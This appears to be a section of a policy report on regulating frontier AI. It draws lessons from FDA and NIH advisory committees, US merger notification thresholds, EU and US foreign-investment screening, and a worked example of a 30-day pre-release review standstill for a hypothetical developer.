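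Regulators usually get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they held up, which may be one reason the FDA was stricter than its committees on new products. But regulators don't lose sales when they follow advice, so the 78% and 88% acceptance rates are very weak evidence of what an AI developer would do with advice that costs it money. The same is true of advice from internal AI safety groups, because it goes to executives whose company would lose money from a delay.

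Early biotechnology companies are a closer match for AI developers. A company without NIH funding had no duty to follow the guidelines, but several brought their plans for large cultures to the RAC anyway, and in 1980 NIH set up a formal scheme for voluntary compliance. Congress had been considering laws on genetic engineering, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily halted some research at its universities. Companies could reasonably expect that ignoring NIH would bring stricter rules. AI developers may feel similar pressure while Congress debates AI bills, but it could disappear if the bills fail.

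### Members, questions and publication

The FDA decides whether to convene an advisory committee and what to ask it. When the FDA consulted its committee on the drug aducanumab, it didn't ask the question on which it later based its approval. The NRC's advisory committee, the ACRS, has a legal duty to examine applications for new reactors, so the NRC can't avoid an awkward opinion by not requesting one. An AI law could copy this by making referral automatic above the threshold and letting reviewers add their own questions.

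Experts in a narrow field often have ties to the companies they judge. Zhang and colleagues found no association between committee members' conflicts of interest and disagreement with the FDA. This doesn't rule out that conflicts influenced the advice, because if a member with a conflict swayed a vote and the FDA then followed it, the study would count that as agreement.

The authority's influence over its advisers can also be a problem. In July 2026 an FDA committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, small protein-like molecules, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) called this a victory for the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting. This doesn't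 prove that the conflicts changed any votes, but an official who can choose the advisers may never need to overrule them. A high rate of accepting their advice would then mean little.

NIH tried to make the RAC more independent of the scientists it oversaw. In December 1978, NIH added 14 members, six of whom weren't biologists (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Non-biologists may be slower to follow the technical argument, but they have less to gain from the research. For the same reason, an AI panel could mix model testers with people from security, medicine or nuclear safety.

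Publishing expert advice makes it harder for an authority to ignore it without anyone noticing, but companies don't want to discuss trade secrets in public. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) held some closed sessions for this reason. An AI panel could also close some sessions and still publish its recommendations, the vote and any dissent.

### When can a review end?

Biologists' worst fears faded as experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria in common use were very unlikely to spread, and years of work produced no known outbreak. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with one strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used. Many of the researchers who worked with that strain no longer had to notify NIH. Because the rules were guidelines, NIH could relax them without waiting for Congress.

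The RAC then began reviewing proposed gene therapy trials one by one in public. The FDA also had to approve these trials, so researchers faced two national reviews of the same plan. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed to abolish the RAC, leave approval to the FDA and create a smaller committee of 6 to 10 people. After objections, NIH kept a smaller RAC but took away its role in approving trials. NIH limited the committee to exceptional trials in 2016 and ended case-by-case review in 2019, when it turned the RAC into a committee on emerging biotechnologies. By then the FDA had approved several gene therapies and had far more experience with them.

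The handover in the 1990s went badly in at least one case. The RAC had persuaded researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to inject an experimental treatment into the bloodstream instead of directly into the liver. The FDA later asked them to return to the original plan, and the RAC, which hardly met during the reorganisation, reportedly never heard about the change. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old patient, died in the trial in 1999. We don't know whether injecting the treatment into the bloodstream would have saved him. An authority that winds down a review should at least make someone responsible for the committee's unresolved concerns.

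It would be harder to know when to stop reviewing AI, because every frontier model is new, whereas the standard strain of *E. coli* changes little from year to year. Suppose the hypothetical Review Office examines 30 similar training runs and finds no serious danger. If one run in ten were dangerous, the chance of 30 safe runs in a row would still be about 4% (0.9³⁰). The record is therefore good evidence only against rates of about 10% or more, and the Office would need around 300 safe runs for equally good evidence against a rate of 1%. These figures also assume that reviewers never miss a danger.

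A clean record is more convincing when there is an explanation for it, as with bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The Office could exempt runs that repeat a well-studied training method below a stated amount of compute, but still require a short notice of each. If an exempt model caused a serious incident or showed an unexpected ability, full review would resume for the whole exempt group.

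## What do merger and investment reviews show about thresholds and waiting periods?

Companies in the United States usually don't need permission to buy other companies, but they must notify the government of large deals and wait before completing them. Officials can use that time to prepare a lawsuit. Economists have also studied how companies behave near the size threshold, which nobody can yet do for AI.

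### How American merger review works

American law has long banned mergers that may substantially reduce competition, but officials used to learn of many too late. Rivals merged quietly, hoping their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. Congress responded to these "midnight mergers" with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, as Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* explains.

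The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adjusts the Act's thresholds every year as the economy grows. Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update* (2026) gives the current ones, which took effect on 17 February. Companies must generally report any deal worth more than $535.5 million. They must also report a deal worth more than $133.9 million if one side has annual sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other has at least $267.8 million. The process then works as follows:

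1. Both companies file with the FTC and the Justice Department. They describe the deal and hand over internal documents about its effect on competition.
2. They wait, in most cases for 30 days, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* (2026). They may not start running the two businesses as one during this time. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for doing so.
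3. If neither agency objects, the wait ends and the companies complete the deal. In a few per cent of cases, an agency sends a "second request" for far more documents and data. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have supplied the material, which often takes months to collect.
4. If the agency still objects, it has to ask a federal court to stop the deal. If it doesn't sue, or if the court refuses, the companies may go ahead.

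This kind of review falls between licensing and advisory review. Unlike with licensing, the deal goes ahead if officials do nothing, and they have to prove their case to stop it. The agency's opinion doesn't bind anyone, but a company that ignores it may have to defend the deal in court, and a long case can ruin a deal even if the company would have won. Most of the mergers that American agencies challenge therefore survive in a changed form, as Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) notes. For example, two merging supermarket chains might sell some of their shops in towns where both operate.

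The government can still sue the companies after the waiting period ends, but undoing a merger is much harder than preventing one. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued to reverse the deal in 2020, and lost at trial in November 2025. The judge considered whether the company still had a monopoly, and by then it was competing with TikTok.

The pause is useful because officials have another law to enforce when it ends. The United States has no comparable federal law against releasing a dangerous AI model. If Congress copied only the waiting period, officials would have 30 days to study a model and persuade its developer, but in most cases they would have no grounds to sue.

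### What happened when the threshold rose

In 2001 an amendment to the Act raised the minimum reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million. Companies reported 4,926 deals in fiscal year 2000 and 1,187 in fiscal year 2002, although the end of the stock market boom caused part of that fall.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used the change to study what happens when companies no longer have to report. It compared deals that the amendment had exempted with larger deals that companies still had to report, before and after 2001. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected both groups equally. In an invented example, mergers between competitors rise from 100 to 150 a year among the newly exempt deals, and from 100 to 110 among the larger ones. The method would attribute 40 of the 50 extra mergers to the exemption.

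Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. The agencies could still have sued over these mergers, since the amendment didn't legalize any mergers, but they rarely investigated deals that nobody had reported. Mergers between competitors rose sharply in the exempt group, and Wollmann attributes essentially all of the increase to companies responding to weaker scrutiny.

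His result suggests that merger review has a large deterrent effect that doesn't appear in the agencies' records, because many companies never propose deals they expect officials to challenge. AI review could similarly lead a developer to drop a risky plan before filing. But companies avoid proposing doubtful mergers largely because a lawsuit may follow, so the study provides little evidence about whether purely advisory review would deter anyone.

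The study also doesn't show that the additional mergers did harm, an objection Stapp (2019) makes in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Two small competitors may merge to cut costs, and customers may benefit. The comparison also assumes that small and large deals would have followed similar trends without the amendment, which is uncertain for a period that included a stock market crash. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, the amendment changed the dollar threshold and also removed a trigger based on the percentage of a company's shares that the buyer acquired, so the study measures the effect of both changes together.

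Later research on American dialysis clinics provides better evidence of harm. Patients need dialysis several times a week and can't travel far, so a merger of two nearby clinics may leave them with no alternative. Microeconomic Insights reports that mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, and that the quality of care fell as local markets became more concentrated. The research estimates that a duty to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Few industries have such small local markets, so the ratio of benefits to costs would probably be much lower elsewhere. But the study shows that a merger's price can be a poor guide to its harm, just as [compute is a poor guide to a model's danger](#).

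### Deals just below the line

Companies can also change a deal to avoid reporting it. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals just below the reporting threshold than expected. The expected number is an estimate that assumes the number of deals would change smoothly with deal value if companies ignored the threshold.

The cluster is good evidence that companies respond to the threshold, because the threshold changes every year and there is no other obvious reason for deal values to follow it. The researchers also found no similar clusters elsewhere. Deals below the threshold tended to have contract terms that left more room to negotiate a lower official value. For instance, a buyer might pay $130 million now and promise more if the business does well.

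It is harder to tell how many of the extra deals were harmful. Some buyers may have wanted only to avoid the filing fee, the lawyers' bills and a month's delay. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* estimates that the agencies would have issued 4% to 6% more second requests if they had reviewed these deals. Profit margins and prices also rose afterwards at the buyers and their competitors, as would be expected if competition had weakened. But companies that choose to stay below the threshold may differ from others in ways that also affect prices. The method also misses deals that were always well below the threshold, such as most purchases of a single dialysis clinic.

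*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) examines unreported purchases of publicly traded companies, whose share price makes a deal's value hard to disguise. It found that after these deals, the buyers and their competitors spent less on research and obtained fewer patents than after mergers that companies had to report. An exempt deal may therefore do harm even if nobody manipulated its size, though smaller deals could also differ from larger ones for other reasons.

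An AI developer could similarly lower its official compute total by moving work into categories that don't count, such as reusable synthetic data. Regulators would find this much harder to detect from statistics, because there are thousands of mergers but few very large training runs. Suppose four runs a year would normally fall just below the compute threshold, and the regulator sees six. That 50% excess is larger than the one for mergers, but chance alone would produce six or more runs in about a fifth of years. The regulator would do better to inspect the records of a few randomly chosen runs below the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to count honestly even when they expected to be exempt.

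### The European Commission's opinions on foreign investment

The European Union has an advisory review of foreign investment much like its review of nuclear projects. If an American company wants to buy a Dutch chip maker, for example, the Dutch government decides whether to allow it, and the European Commission and other member states can only advise. Jones Day's *Beware Of FDI Screening* (2026) explains that an investor can't complete a notifiable deal until the national authority approves it, so for the investor the national review is a form of licensing.

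Under the current rules, which date from 2019, the national government must give the Commission's opinion "due consideration". If the deal affects a programme of EU interest, such as the bloc's research funding, the government must take "utmost account" of the opinion and explain any decision not to follow it.

The Commission seldom gives a formal opinion on an investment. Member states notified it of 667 investments in 2025, up 40% from the year before. Politis' *Έκθεση Κομισιόν* (2026) reports that 88% of these cases closed within the first 15 days. The other 12%, about 80 cases, went to a more detailed assessment. The Commission issued an opinion on fewer than 2% of the 667, or at most 13. Of the deals they formally decided, national authorities approved 87% without conditions and 9% with conditions, and banned about 1%.

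No public count shows how often governments followed the European Commission's advice. The Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025) describes transparency about individual deals as "neither possible nor appropriate" because of the security interests involved. The small number of opinions could mean that most deals were harmless, or that officials settled problems informally.

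The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will replace these rules from 17 January 2028. The Commission will be able to issue an opinion if it thinks a deal is likely to harm security or public order in more than one member state, if the deal is likely to harm an EU programme, or if the Commission has relevant information. It will normally have to do so within 30 days of receiving the notification, or within 25 days of receiving any further information it has asked for. The national government won't be able to decide until the deadline has passed, except in an emergency.

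Governments will then have to give all opinions "due consideration". A government that receives one must hold a meeting if the Commission asks for it. Within seven days after its decision takes effect, the government must send the Commission a summary of its reasons, including why it disagreed with the opinion if it did. Under the revision, the duty to explain extends to every opinion, although "due consideration" sounds slightly weaker than the "utmost account" that governments now owe to opinions about EU programmes. The explanation goes to the Commission and the member states concerned, so the public may never see it.

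The new regulation also requires every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive companies, including those that research listed AI technologies, before the investments are completed. It covers foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary inside the EU, which the 2019 rules did not. And the Commission will be able to give an opinion on two or more investments that could be harmful in combination. A similar rule for AI would help when a developer trains several models, each below the threshold, and then combines them.

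### How the United States reviews deals that nobody filed

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that examines foreign investments for risks to national security. Filing is required for some deals but voluntary for most. According to its annual report for 2025, CFIUS has up to 45 days to review a deal and can then investigate for up to 45 more. If it can't resolve a risk by agreeing on conditions with the companies, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and can order the buyer to sell.

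Companies have a strong reason to file even when they don't have to. CFIUS can review completed deals that nobody filed, and HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that this power never expires. A deal that CFIUS has cleared gets a "safe harbor", meaning the government won't normally reopen it. The main exceptions are for companies that gave false information or broke the conditions of their approval.

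CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. According to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, CFIUS examined 90 such deals in 2025, opened official inquiries into 62, and asked for a filing in nine. It reviewed 347 deals in total. Few unfiled deals led to a request, but an investor can't know in advance whether its own will.

The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in two stages, in 2016 and 2018, without filing with CFIUS. CFIUS objected in 2019, and Kunlun sold the app the following year. By then, engineers in Beijing had reportedly had access to the personal information of millions of Americans, and the sale couldn't take back anything they might have learned or copied.

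| | US merger review | EU investment screening from 2028 | US investment screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the companies file? | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes, for listed sensitive targets | Only for some deals |
| Who can stop the deal? | A court | The national government | The president |
| Is any of the advice non-binding? | The agencies' view, until a court rules | The Commission's opinion | CFIUS's referral to the president |
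| Can the government act on an unfiled deal later? | Yes, through the courts | Yes, for at least two years if it needed approval | Yes, with no time limit |

A voluntary AI review could copy the safe harbor for investments, a promise not to reopen a completed review. This would give developers a better reason to take part. Anthropic had no such protection when it had to take Fable 5 offline. The promise would have to be narrower for AI, because people often discover new abilities or ways around safeguards after a model is released. It could end when such a discovery substantially changed the risk, or when the developer gave the model important new tools.

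A law also has to say what happens to its deadlines when government funding lapses. CFIUS reports that funding lapses stopped the clock on its cases for more than 120 days in total. If the clock on an AI standstill also stopped, a developer could be delayed several months for reasons unrelated to its model. If the clock kept running, the standstill might expire before anyone had tested the model.

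### A 30-day standstill for an AI model

Suppose a law requires Larkfield to give reviewers a finished model and then wait 30 days before releasing it. This wait is compulsory, unlike the [30-day access period](#) in the American executive order. Larkfield expects to earn $20 million a day from the model and plans to release it as soon as it can.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 1 | Larkfield files and gives the reviewers access |
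| 6 April | 6 | The reviewers finish setting up their tests |
| 22 April | 22 | They find an easy way to make the model attack industrial control systems |
| 29 April | 29 | After repeating the test, they report it and recommend a fix that takes 21 days |
| 30 April | 30 | The standstill ends |
| 1 May | | Planned release |

If the review is purely advisory, Larkfield has one day to read the findings and can then release the model. If Larkfield follows the advice, it works on the fix from 30 April to 20 May and releases the model on 21 May, 20 days late, which costs it $400 million. Its sales staff have probably already promised customers the model for 1 May, which makes the delay even harder to accept.

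The reviewers could have made their advice cheaper to follow by telling Larkfield about the problem on day 22, before they were certain. Larkfield would then have finished the fix on 13 May and lost 13 days of income, or $260 million. Some early warnings would be wrong, but engineers can begin checking a provisional finding without stopping other work.

An earlier filing would help even more. If Larkfield had filed on 10 March for the same release date, day 29 would have been 7 April, and Larkfield could have finished the fix on 28 April and released the model on time. When a 30-day standstill ends the day before release, the developer has no time to fix a problem that reviewers find near the end. The law could require developers to file at least 60 days before release and reviewers to report within 30 days of filing. This would only work if the model were nearly finished when the developer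 filed, because later training could make the results out of date.

If officials could also ask a court to stop a release likely to cause severe harm, a report on day 29 would leave them one day to prepare evidence and find a judge. Merger officials avoid this problem by sending a second request before the first wait ends, which extends the wait. An AI law could similarly let reviewers extend the standstill once they had a specific concern. In this case, they could have done so on day 22, without having to prove anything yet.

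The law could allow only one extension, of perhaps 30 days, to keep repeated extensions from becoming a veto. When it ended, officials would have to go to court or let the release proceed. Larkfield could also offer to hold the model until 21 May, much as merging companies often sign timing agreements promising not to complete a deal before a certain date. That would get officials the fix without a lawsuit and spare Larkfield the risk of a longer delay.

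The law must also specify what Larkfield can't do during the 30 days. If the law bans only public release, Larkfield's staff could connect the model to the company's own systems on 1 April, three weeks before anyone discovers that the model can attack industrial equipment. A stricter version, based on the merger rule against combining businesses early, would let staff test the model but not yet use it for ordinary work.

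A developer can't recall a model's parameters once it has published them, so there is a good case for a longer waiting period before publishing them than before offering the model as a service.
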